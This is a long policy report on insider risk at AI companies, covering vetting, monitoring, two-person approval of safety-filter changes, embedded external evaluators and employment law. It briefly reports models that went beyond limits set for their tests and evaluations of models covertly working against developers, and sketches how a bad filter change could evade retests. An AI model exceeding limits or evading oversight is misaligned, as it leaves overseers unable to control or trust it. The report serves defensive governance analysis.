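The team should also write down why it closed a case. The American standards require agencies to document each matter and resolve it in good time. A written reason keeps an innocent employee from having to answer the same suspicion twice, and it lets a later auditor check the decision.

The last step is the employee's departure, which is awkward when it is involuntary. Security Today reports that CISA advises managers handling a dismissal to coordinate with technology and security staff, remove physical and remote access according to the risk, recover equipment and prevent unescorted visits afterwards. Linwei Ding and, allegedly, Xuechen Li copied files before they resigned, so the company should also review a departing employee's logs from the previous few months.

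Because no checklist can erase what a red-teamer remembers, the company's only option is to make that knowledge outdated by fixing the weaknesses she knew about, starting with the worst.

### The critical-path model

Eric Shaw and Laura Sellers offered an influential account of how an employee becomes a threat in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (2015), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. They described four things that tend to come before a hostile act:

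- Predisposition: a history or trait the person already had, such as earlier rule-breaking, a psychiatric condition or trouble getting on with people.
- Stress: a personal, professional or financial blow.
- Concerning behaviour: conduct that others could notice, such as quarrels, security violations or unexplained travel.
- Poor organisational response: managers ignore the behaviour, investigate it badly or handle it in a way that makes things worse.

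A hypothetical analyst fell out with colleagues in her last two jobs, and now the company passes her over for promotion. She begins arguing in meetings and opening cases outside her queue. Her manager, who hates confrontation, says nothing for four months, then quietly stops inviting her to meetings. By now she has a grievance, access and good reason to think nobody is paying attention.

The model is useful in practice because an employer completely controls the last stage. The employer cannot change the analyst's past and may not be able to promote her, but the manager could have spoken to her in the first week.

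Some evidence supports putting weight on the employer's part. The *Insider Data Collection Study* (2013) examined more than 120 British insider cases for the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, the forerunner of Britain's National Protective Security Authority. It found a clear link between insider acts and weaknesses in how the employer managed people and security, including poor use of audits and poor communication between departments. The pressures that Katherine Herbig found behind many American spies' betrayals fit the earlier stages.

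All this evidence shares a weakness, because the researchers began with people who had done harm and looked backwards for warning signs. Gardner and colleagues draw on a collection that includes only cases in which a court convicted the insider or found them liable. To learn how much a divorce or a feud raises the risk, a researcher would also need to follow employees who went through one and did nothing wrong, and they far outnumber those who did harm. In a company of 2,000, hundreds of people will have a bad year, and perhaps none of them will harm the company.

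Some insiders also don't follow the path the model describes. The soldier who misused the NSA's system did so on his first day with access, before his superiors had time to respond badly. A planted insider will try to look content. The model is therefore better as advice to managers than as a way of scoring staff, because dealing promptly and fairly with an angry employee is sensible even if she was never going to do any harm.

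### One change to a safety filter

Much of the programme watches people, but it can also monitor the systems they might damage. Gardner and colleagues include controls on system changes among their 22 practices. Such controls would apply to a guardrail if, for example, chemistry teachers complained that a filter for chemical weapons kept blocking their lessons and an engineer wanted to make it less strict.

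1. **Request.** She writes down the change, the reason and the result she expects, for instance that false alarms will fall from 40 a day to ten and the filter will miss no more dangerous requests than before.
2. **Independent second approval.** The software picks a qualified colleague at random, who neither reports to her nor helped with the change. It will not put the change into effect until he agrees.
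3. **Unalterable log.** The system records the old setting, the new one, both names and the time, and stores the record where neither of them can edit it.
4. **Automatic retest.** The software runs a fixed set of dangerous and harmless requests through the new filter. If it misses more of the dangerous ones than the old filter did, the old setting comes back by itself.
5. **Later audit.** Some weeks afterwards, a person from another team picks a sample of past changes and compares what the engineers promised with what happened in real use.

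The second step is the two-person rule, and its value depends heavily on how people carry it out. In an invented example, 0.2 per cent of the staff who approve changes are malicious and would approve any bad change. The rest are honest, but they give 10 per cent of their approvals without reading the request. Assume for now that an honest approver who reads the request always spots a bad change.

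The chance that a bad change gets past one randomly chosen approver is then:

0.002 + (0.998 × 0.10) = 0.1018, or about 10 per cent

Inattention accounts for 0.0998 of that, or 98 per cent of the failures, and malicious approvers account for the other 2 per cent. The next table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time.

| Arrangement | Share of bad changes approved |
|---|---|
| One random approver, as above | 10.2% |
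| No malicious approvers at all | 10.0% |
| Honest approvers skip the reading half as often | 5.2% |
| Two random approvers, each deciding independently | 1.0% |
| Honest approvers who read still miss one bad change in five | 28.1% |

Perfect vetting of the approvers would hardly help. Halving the number of requests approved without being read would nearly halve the failures, and a company can do this by giving approvers enough time and fewer requests. The last row may be the most realistic, because a harmful change to a filter can look reasonable to someone who reads it.

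The 1 per cent in the table is probably too low. Two approvers may each read less carefully because they know the other is also checking, and then their mistakes are no longer independent.

Choosing approvers at random matters because it stops an engineer from picking one who doesn't read the changes. Suppose nine out of ten approvers read everything and the tenth is too busy to read anything. With random assignment, about 10 per cent of changes go unread. But an engineer who can choose her own approver can send all her bad changes to the tenth, who will pass them without knowing they are bad.

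The later steps catch more of the bad changes. Out of 1,000, about 102 get past the random approver in the first row. If the retest catches 70 per cent of those, 31 remain, and if the audit examines one change in five and recognises every bad one it examines, about 24 are never caught. These figures are also invented, and they overstate how well the retest works. An engineer who knows which requests it uses could make a change that affects only other requests, so a different team should choose the test requests and keep them secret.

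Emergencies need a separate rule. If a filter starts blocking a hospital's ordinary questions at three in the morning, the engineer on duty may have to act alone. The company can allow this as long as her change expires after a day unless a second person approves it.

### What monitoring catches

Nobody has good figures for how many malicious insiders workplace monitoring detects, because nobody knows how many escape it.

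At the NSA, reviews of search records uncovered only a third of the proven cases of misuse. Security Today reports research, cited by CISA, in which organisations took an average of 81 days to contain an insider incident, counting only the incidents they knew about.

Academics often test detection software on artificial data, since few employers will hand over real logs. Carnegie Mellon produced the best-known set. One widely used version describes an imaginary company with 1,000 staff, 70 of them malicious. Researchers regularly report catching more than 90 per cent of the insiders in such data. But 7 per cent is an extraordinarily high share of malicious staff for any employer, and the invented insiders behave as the programmers thought insiders would. The results are useful for comparing one piece of software with another, but they are a poor guide to how many alerts would be right in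 a real company.

False alarms also add up because the software runs continuously. A company of 2,000 people, each working 250 days a year, has about 500,000 person-days of activity to monitor. If the software wrongly flags one in 1,000 of them, the company will get 500 false alerts a year, or two every working day. Investigating them at three hours each would take 1,500 hours, most of one investigator's year. Investigators who get tired skim the alerts, much as tired approvers do.

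Government inspections haven't shown whether the programmes work. The task force set up by Executive Order 13587 assesses whether agencies comply with the standards, and an agency can appoint its senior official, train everyone on time and pass inspection without having caught anyone. In an FAQ on a later framework for improving the programmes, the task force said its assessments would evolve to include measures of effectiveness, which suggests that compliance was the main test until then.

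The case for logging is stronger than the case for automatic detection. Once Google had a reason to investigate Ding, its stored records let it trace what he had copied. Logs also let a company clear someone wrongly suspected, as Steven Hatfill was in the investigation of the 2001 anthrax attacks.

### What surveillance does to loyalty

Monitoring people more closely can sometimes make them behave worse. In a survey of American workers for *Stripped of Agency* (2023), Chase Thiel and colleagues found that those whose employers monitored them admitted to more rule-breaking, such as taking unapproved breaks or deliberately working slowly. The survey alone can't show that monitoring caused this, because employers with unruly staff have more reason to monitor them. So the researchers also ran an experiment in which they gave every participant a chance to cheat and told some that they were under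 electronic surveillance. The participants who were told this cheated more than the others.

The researchers attributed the effect to people feeling less responsible for their own conduct when they are under surveillance. It was weaker when participants thought they were treated fairly. Cheating on an experimental task is very different from selling a list of a model's weaknesses, so the study is more a warning about resentment than an estimate of insider risk.

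Carnegie Mellon researchers have studied what they call positive deterrence, which means giving people reasons to stay loyal as well as reasons to fear being caught. In 2016 they compared how often organisations had insider incidents with how far staff felt supported by their employer, engaged in their jobs and connected to their colleagues. Gardner and colleagues report that insider misbehaviour tended to be less common where staff felt more supported, and their guide recommends positive incentives as one of its 22 practices.

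A correlation like this has more than one possible explanation. Support may make people loyal, or a well-run organisation may both treat its staff decently and keep better control of its systems. A betrayal may also lead an organisation to tighten its rules, which leaves everyone feeling less supported. The recommended measures are cheap and worth having anyway: fair treatment, manageable workloads, and managers who listen to complaints. CISA's older guide, which the American Public Power Association quotes, also links a culture of reporting to an organisation's investment in its people's well-being.

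This argument is stronger for guardrail reviewers, who already spend their days reviewing material about abuse, weapons and threats. If the company records every keystroke and treats a visit to a therapist as a warning sign, it may lose the good will that leads them to report a colleague's odd behaviour or their own mistakes. A company can avoid some of this by focusing its monitoring on critical assets. For example, logging each time someone opens the filter settings is easier to justify to staff than taking screenshots of their screens every five minutes.

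### Testing people in secret

Security teams test computer systems by attacking them, and they might be able to test employees the same way. For example, a company could have an actor pose as a foreign agent and offer a randomly chosen engineer $50,000 for a list of weaknesses.

Kelly thinks running stings on randomly chosen employees would be highly unusual, even for a government. Police do run stings, but they first need enough evidence about a particular person to justify a full investigation. A sting may also amount to entrapment, which means inducing someone to commit an offence they were not otherwise disposed to commit. And a convincing sting would be expensive, because it would have to spend as long winning someone's trust as real recruiters of spies do.

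He also observed that employees, unlike computer systems, have constitutional rights. In the United States, those rights mainly restrict the government, so a private company has more legal freedom than the FBI, but it would still face the other objections. A failed test would be hard to interpret, because a person who gives in once to a carefully designed temptation might never have met one in ordinary life. Even employees who passed would learn that their employer had tried to corrupt them.

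The accepted exception is the phishing test, in which a company sends its own staff an imitation scam email to see who clicks on it. Kelly admitted that he had fallen for one. People who fail are usually given a short training course, and he had never heard of anyone being fired for it. The test is tolerable because it checks for carelessness, everyone knows that it happens, and the consequences of failing are minor.

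American airport security tests its screeners by sending forbidden objects through the scanners, as Kelly described, and an AI company could test its guardrail reviewers the same way. It might plant 50 faulty filter changes a year among the real requests, with software that prevents any of them from taking effect. If approvers pass five of them, the company has a rough estimate that one bad change in ten gets through, without having questioned anyone's loyalty. But a planted case won't expose a corrupt approver who rejects every faulty change except his accomplice's. Telling staff about the practice in advance keeps it fair and probably makes them read more carefully.

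### Who watches the insider-risk team

The insider-risk team can read colleagues' activity logs, disciplinary records and interview notes. A corrupt member could warn an accomplice, bury an alert or look up a rival's medical leave. They could also check whether they were under investigation themselves, as Hanssen tried to do by searching for his own name in the FBI's case system. An honest but overeager member could hound a colleague for months.

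The *National Insider Threat Policy* and its standards place several checks on the programme. Only staff who need the records may see them, and team members must be trained in privacy law and the consequences of misusing what they read. Lawyers and privacy officials must help design the programme, and the agency head appoints officials to review whether it follows the rules. The task force can also send its own assessors. The internal review is probably the weakest check, because the reviewers and the programme both answer to the agency head.

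Kelly recommends keeping the insider-risk team somewhat separate from the security department, for the same reason that companies keep audit committees separate from management. A security chief who also runs the investigations might be slow to open one that would expose his own department's failures. Official rules don't always require this separation. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency says the security officer at a company with a clearance may also be its senior official for insider threats. A firm with 30 employees may have nobody else to do the job, but a large AI company can appoint someone else.

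Most of the remaining safeguards apply the rules for guardrails to the team itself. Another department logs investigators' searches. Closing a serious alert takes two people. Nobody can open a file about themselves, and an alert about a member of the team goes to someone outside it, such as the company's chief lawyer. An alert about the chief lawyer or the chief executive has to go to the board. The team needs to know this in advance, since few investigators will improvise a way to report their own boss.

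Checking the investigators does not require an endless chain of watchers, because each level has far less to check than the one below it. Eight investigators might watch 2,000 people, and one auditor working a few days a month could recheck one in 20 of the alerts they close. Executives would find it harder to pressure an outside auditor, but the auditor would also become an insider, with access to some of the company's most sensitive personnel files. The auditor should therefore see a random sample of closed cases with the names removed, and ask for a name only when something looks wrong.

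## How do AI companies vet staff, contractors and outside evaluators?

The largest AI companies say they guard against insiders, but they publish few details of how they vet staff, and outsiders have confirmed very little. The public knows more about the outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to admit in autumn 2026, partly because the evaluators have published some of their terms. OpenAI must approve at least some of the people who will examine it, which helps protect its secrets but could also let it keep critics out.

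### What the companies say about their own staff

*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report in which Anthropic said it runs strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. Outsiders can't tell from that statement whether "strict" means a long interview or a commercial search for criminal convictions. Anthropic also wrote in its stock-market filing that people have sought jobs there under false identities, so it presumably checks identities with some care.

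OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, lists layered controls on network, device and personnel risks. The company protects unreleased model weights with encryption, continuous monitoring, detailed logs and multi-party approval, a form of the two-person rule. A spokesperson told The Wall Street Journal, in an article republished by Mint, that OpenAI's security team includes people with experience in insider risk.

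The framework mentions SOC 2 Type II evaluations, in which an outside auditor tests whether a company's security controls worked over several months. These evaluations are probably the closest thing to independent confirmation, but the auditor tests the controls the company has described, and companies usually show the full report only to customers who agree to keep it confidential. System cards mostly cover how models behave, so they are unlikely to include promises about staff.

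None of these statements mentions guardrail reviewers as a group that needs special vetting, although nuclear operators do single out the staff who protect their systems.

### Guarded offices, intelligence recruits and spy training

Reporters have learned more about AI companies' office security and recruitment than about their background checks. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had hired people from the CIA and restricted access to parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Private and public meeting rooms there have different access rules. Anthropic has recruited people from US intelligence for "internal risk" roles, in which they monitor its own staff. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building in Menlo Park that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

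Former intelligence officers know how foreign services recruit people, which few software engineers do, but they lose access to intelligence files when they leave government. Hiring an experienced security chief also did not prevent an alleged bugging at OpenAI. According to Constantin, Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, became OpenAI's global head of corporate security in August 2025, about 13 months before staff found a recorder that Abdulrahman Alfozan allegedly planted.

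Turnstiles would help against another hidden recorder but do little to stop a guardrail reviewer from misusing her access, since she does that from her own desk.

OpenAI also trains its staff to recognise approaches by spies. In one scenario, a stranger with a child befriends an employee at a San Francisco playground and asks about work. In another, a foreign intelligence service sends a woman with champagne to an American diplomat's hotel room, then another woman, then a young man. According to the Wall Street Journal article in Mint, the company tells staff not to wear its logo outside the office and to wipe their whiteboards in case cleaners or kitchen workers are compromised. Employees at Anthropic and Google have heard similar warnings about spies.

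This training is cheap and is aimed at loyal people whom an outsider might befriend, bribe or blackmail. It won't stop someone who has already decided to take secrets. OpenAI could get a rough idea of whether the training works by counting how many approaches staff report before and after a session, though a rise might also mean that spies were making more approaches.

### Years of warnings at OpenAI

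In November 2026 The Indian Express carried a Reuters investigation that drew largely on five people familiar with OpenAI's security. They said staff had taken concerns to top executives and the board before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Some came to believe that managers cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic.

Their most important complaint was about OpenAI's code, most of which the company kept in a single shared repository, or monorepo. Anyone with access could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The monorepo was dense and complicated, which may once have deterred a thief, but an AI agent can now search it.

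OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. Three people said that employees often modified internal tools, including the sandboxes where researchers stress-test new models, and that the modified versions were not always checked for security problems. This directly concerns red-teamers because their work depends on such tools.

In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He shared it with some board members after an outside hacker had broken in and taken details of the GPT-4 model. OpenAI said the hacker had reached only Slack channels that were open to the whole company, which implies that every employee could read those details too.

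OpenAI disputes how much the monorepo exposes. It said that the monorepo doesn't contain all of its code or the model weights, and that much of its most sensitive work is in separate stores with strict access controls. It has restricted access to sensitive work and now reviews its internal tools regularly. Both accounts could be true, since a store can expose many projects without exposing the most valuable ones. Neither account shows where OpenAI keeps the code for its safety filters or the red-teamers' findings.

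The warnings came mostly from unnamed people, and those who had complained are probably the most likely to talk to reporters after an arrest. But a claim by Hacktron AI, an outside security firm, gives the warnings some support. The firm said that three of its researchers broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts in July 2026 and reached some internal systems, including the monorepo. If so, a few stolen accounts were enough to reach the shared code. OpenAI thanked the researchers and said it had acted to reduce the risk of similar attacks.

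Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive at OpenAI, has taken charge of securing its internal systems, and in August he moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to that work, according to one of Reuters' sources. After Reuters asked for comment, OpenAI announced another "internal security sprint". The number of engineers shows how much effort OpenAI is making, but it would be more useful to know how many employees can still open code they don't need.

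In late October a start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had hacked into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included some business contact information and basic account records.

### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, published by RAND in 2024, gives companies a public benchmark for this kind of security. It lists 38 ways an attacker might steal weights and defines five security levels, each by the strongest attacker that a company at that level could probably stop. The last column below combines RAND's recommendations for level 3 with what the definitions imply for the other levels.

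| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of the attack | What this means for insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Insiders are not the main concern |
| 2 | A skilled professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Insiders are still not the main concern |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million | An insider-risk programme, and far fewer people with access to weights |
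| 4 | A leading state's ordinary operations | 100 professionals, a year, up to $10 million | Security must hold even if a state recruits an employee |
| 5 | A leading state's top-priority operations | 1,000 professionals, several years, up to $1 billion | Security must hold even if a state makes an exceptional effort to recruit or plant people |

RAND thought that no company could reach level 5 at the time, and that doing so would probably need government help.

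Other standards have built on this work. In a 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind recommended roughly level 2 for a model that could help with weapons of mass destruction, and level 4 for one that could fully automate AI research. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI covers insiders more directly, listing background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably gain, access to unreleased weights. OpenAI offers its governance framework partly as a public summary of how it follows this code.

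Anthropic loosened its "ASL-3" security standard in May 2025, just before first applying it to a model. The amended policy no longer required the standard to stop sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. Anthropic was open about this gap, but these insiders could do the most harm.

All of these standards are mainly about theft. An enforcement analyst could take a bribe to clear a dangerous account without accessing the model weights, so a company could meet RAND's level 4 without checking its analysts' decisions.

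The public evidence on the five companies is uneven:

| Company | What it states | What the press reports | What outsiders have found |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Controls on personnel risks; multi-party approval and logs for unreleased weights | CIA recruits, guarded offices, spy training, years of staff warnings | By its own account, auditors test its controls; a security firm says it reached the monorepo |
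| Anthropic | Strict vetting, access controls, insider-risk monitoring | Intelligence recruits for "internal risk" roles; warnings about spies | A start-up says it reached internal Slack channels |
| Google | Security goals based on RAND's levels | Warnings to staff about spies | Linwei Ding's prosecution exposed gaps in its monitoring |
| Meta | Little on vetting | A restricted building for its most advanced lab | Nothing on vetting |
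| xAI | Promised mandatory review of changes to Grok's instructions | Alleged theft by a departing engineer | Nothing on vetting |

### Contractors

The public knows least about how companies screen the contractors who label data and moderate conversations. Specialist firms often recruit and pay these workers, so the AI company may know a worker only as an account number. If a worker lends his account to someone else, the identity check he passed when he signed up no longer shows who is doing the work.

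Applicants who use false identities would probably find it easier to get online piecework than an engineering job, since piecework may not require an interview. Martin and Mercer's complaint that companies know little about the people who fine-tune their models therefore applies to those people's identities as well as their ethics.

One way to limit what a dishonest contractor can do is to give each answer to three raters picked at random and go with the majority. If 1 per cent of raters are dishonest, at least two of the three will be dishonest only about three times in 10,000. This protection disappears if dishonest raters can arrange to work on the same answers. When the material is private, the method also exposes a user's conversation to three strangers instead of one.

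Vetting and narrow access matter more for moderators who read private conversations. An AI company could require the labelling firm to confirm the moderators' identities repeatedly and to let the company audit those checks.

### Anthropic's choice of Accenture

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. Embedded evaluators go further by working inside the company. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit them, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access".

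Six days after Amodei's promise, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as a partner. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that embedded evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's. They would watch models in training, follow decisions about releasing them and speak directly to staff. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic said it was still working out many of the details, which presumably include how it will vet Accenture's people.

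According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, although it thinks funding should eventually come from a shared pool or from governments. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on what makes an embedded evaluator independent. One of their minimum conditions was that the evaluator have no other significant business with frontier AI companies. Accenture appears to fail this condition because, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out, it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic.

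Anthropic was also in talks with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and would use its own funding. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. An evaluator with no connection to the industry would be easier to trust, but few people learn to test frontier models without working with someone who builds them.

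Accenture will do similar work for other AI developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. If the same consultants move between companies, some of them could learn the weaknesses of several companies' guardrails, knowledge that hardly any employee has.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations, each of which has a separate task. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describe the tasks in some detail.

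| Organisation | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by reward) | Saved versions of the model, records of its behaviour and monitoring records from that run |
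| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models and selected tests |
| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has explained its terms most fully. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI must approve each embedded Transluce staff member after a review, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. OpenAI supplies the workspace and on-site devices and covers computing costs, but does not pay Transluce. Transluce said that the access is not comparable to an employee's.

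OpenAI also limits whom some assessors can talk to. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak with. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack. OpenAI replied in the same piece that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that there are no standards yet for this kind of work.

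The confidentiality rules apply to conversations as well as documents. If an engineer told Apollo's team over lunch that somebody had switched off a monitoring system for a week, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. That right is valuable, but readers would still not learn about the monitoring system.

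OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The unredacted report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. In September OpenAI had also asked assessors to allow time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such a delay is reasonable when a report describes a weakness that criminals could use.

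Critics say all this falls well short of Altman's promise. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in the autumn, called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon. He knows the subject well because he was the technical contact for the outsiders who investigated OpenAI's part in the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face. But he is in dispute with the company. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports a narrower concern from Nightingale's researchers, who said the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

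The critics are right that the programme falls short of what was promised. Still, six assessors with four months inside the company should learn far more than the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack, who had six days on site.

### Who should vet the examiners?

AI companies need to check who outside evaluators are before letting them inspect unreleased models, because good evaluators learn things that an attacker would pay to know. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that in 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks online, and built an attack that worked about half the time. CAISI was working with OpenAI, which could then fix the flaws, but a dishonest evaluator could have kept them secret.

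Honest testers can also cause accidents, and some tests use models with lowered safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which models went beyond the limits set for their tests. It blamed a combination of test configurations, controls and more capable models, and did not suggest that anyone had acted in bad faith. Vetting individual testers for loyalty would not have helped, though checking how competently their organisations run tests might have.

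A company can misuse the power to refuse people. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20 researchers are qualified for a team of six, and four of them have publicly criticised the company. If the evaluator picked at random, the team would include at least one critic about 79 per cent of the time. The company could reduce that to zero by refusing all four. It could cite a conflict of interest for one critic, a past leak for another and foreign ties for the other two, and each reason might sound fair. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has done this, but an outsider would struggle to tell if it had.

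Four kinds of organisation could do the vetting:

| Who vets | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| The AI company | Knows what it has to protect; can act quickly | Can exclude critics and call it security |
| The evaluator's own employer | The company can't pick its examiners | The company must trust someone else's checks; a small nonprofit may lack the skill or money |
| A government | Can search intelligence files and punish false answers | Slow; may exclude foreigners or people whom officials dislike |
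| A neutral body | Has no stake in the findings; one check could serve every company | Needs money and legal authority; its files would attract spies |

Some people want the government to do the assessing too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* argues that government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new private industry, since there are only about five frontier companies to examine. CAISI and its British counterpart already test some models under voluntary agreements, and both can use government vetting for their own staff.

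Relying on a government for vetting would shift the conflict of interest to that government. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, is among those who have questioned METR's independence. An official who shared his view could refuse clearances to METR's staff and keep the reasons secret. Government vetting is also slow. The US government's high-risk background investigations recently took an average of 82 days, almost twice as long as Transluce's whole pilot.

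Vetting by a neutral body looks more promising for most examiners. The body could confirm their identity, past employment, references and financial interests, then issue a pass that every AI company accepts. The companies could pay into a common fund so that no single company controlled the budget. Anthropic eventually wants the evaluations themselves to be funded this way. The body could not search intelligence files, so examiners who work on the most dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, might still need a government check.

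The company should keep the right to object to a candidate, since it may know something the neutral body doesn't, such as that the candidate is suing it. But it should have to give its reason in writing, from a short list of permitted grounds, and let someone outside the company decide. It should also publish how many people it rejected. Transluce has already promised to report which requests for access OpenAI declines, and a count of rejected examiners would reveal nothing secret.

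The company would also keep control of practical security. It can provide the devices, log what examiners open and stop them from copying files, no matter who vetted them. OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce already includes on-site devices and a route for complaints, which go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee. The committee is meant to be independent of management, but it is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so an examiner whom OpenAI rejects cannot appeal to anyone outside OpenAI.

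## What limits do employment law, fairness and whistleblowing place on vetting?

A private company may check a guardrail reviewer's past and record much of what she does at work. American law mostly regulates how the company does this and why it may reject someone, while European law also restricts how much information it may collect. The law is least clear when a company looks for disgruntled employees copying documents and finds someone who is trying to report a danger. This problem became a public dispute when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026.

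### Background checks on American staff

Suppose an AI company in San Francisco pays an agency for a background check on a red-teamer it wants to hire. Under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, the company must tell her about the check in a separate document and get her written permission. If it then wants to reject her because of the report, it must first send her a copy and a summary of her rights, so that she can point out any mistakes.

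California, where most leading AI companies have their headquarters, has its own law on investigative reports. It requires an employer to describe the nature and scope of the inquiry and tell the applicant that she can ask for the report, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment of herself. His concern is reasonable, since a candidate who worked for a foreign service would learn what the investigators knew, but an honest candidate can't correct an assessment she never sees.

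Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive material and send the company only a recommendation. A June 2026 presidential memorandum already lists personnel vetting among the kinds of help that national-security agencies may offer AI companies. Sending only a recommendation would protect the government's sources, but a rejected candidate would have even less chance of finding out why.

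California generally forbids employers to ask about convictions before making a conditional offer, and it allows credit checks only for certain jobs, including those with access to trade secrets. A red-teamer who knows a model's weaknesses probably has such access, but a contractor who rates harmless answers may not.

The rules are looser once a company suspects an employee of misconduct. It can hire outside investigators without telling her first, but the federal act still requires it to give her a summary of their findings if it punishes her because of them.

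### Polygraphs, work computers and personal phones

An AI company can't make a lie-detector test part of hiring its reviewers. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 forbids most private employers from even asking for one, with exceptions for some security firms and drug companies. The exception most likely to help an AI company covers an ongoing investigation into a specific loss, such as theft or sabotage. The company must have reasonable grounds to suspect the employee it wants to test and must state those grounds to her in writing. She can refuse the test, and the company can't dismiss her for refusing or on the test result alone.

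So if 40 engineers could have copied a stolen file, the company couldn't give all 40 a polygraph test just because they had access. The exception fits the scientific evidence fairly well, since polygraphs work better for investigating a specific incident than for general screening.

American employers have much more freedom to monitor their own computers, especially if staff have agreed to it. Some states, including New York, require written notice. A reviewer should assume that her employer can log every conversation she opens on a work machine.

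Personal phones get more protection. California generally forbids an employer to ask for an employee's private messages. The employer may ask for messages it reasonably believes are relevant to a misconduct investigation, but may use them only for that investigation.

### Citizenship, national origin and export rules

US immigration law forbids most employers from rejecting refugees, people with asylum or certain permanent residents because they aren't citizens. People on temporary work visas don't have that protection, but the Civil Rights Act of 1964 protects them, like everyone else, from discrimination based on national origin. There are exceptions where a law, an executive order or a government contract requires citizenship, and for jobs with formal national-security requirements. An AI company could therefore require citizenship for a classified Pentagon project, but not for all its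 work on chemical-weapons filters just because its security chief preferred citizens.

Export rules push companies in the opposite direction. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technical information to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. In an example from Lawfare, an American red-teamer in Washington sends test results to a British colleague in California. If the results contain controlled information, she has exported it to the UK.

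This affects guardrail reviewers more than most staff, because testing whether a model can help build a weapon may produce information that the rules control. If the company needs a licence, it must apply separately for each foreign employee and keep that person off the controlled work while it waits. The rules on military technology set a policy of refusing licences for Chinese nationals. A Chinese red-teamer might therefore be able to test a model for fraud and scams but have to stay out of certain tests on chemical or biological weapons.

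Just Security recommends the written plans that defence and semiconductor firms use to control such access. Under these plans, most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government lists. Those who query unreleased models or run weapons tests would also answer questions about their foreign contacts, and the few who could move model weights or switch off safeguards would face the closest scrutiny. The company would log people's prompts and the model's outputs, because a model can generate controlled information that was never in any file.

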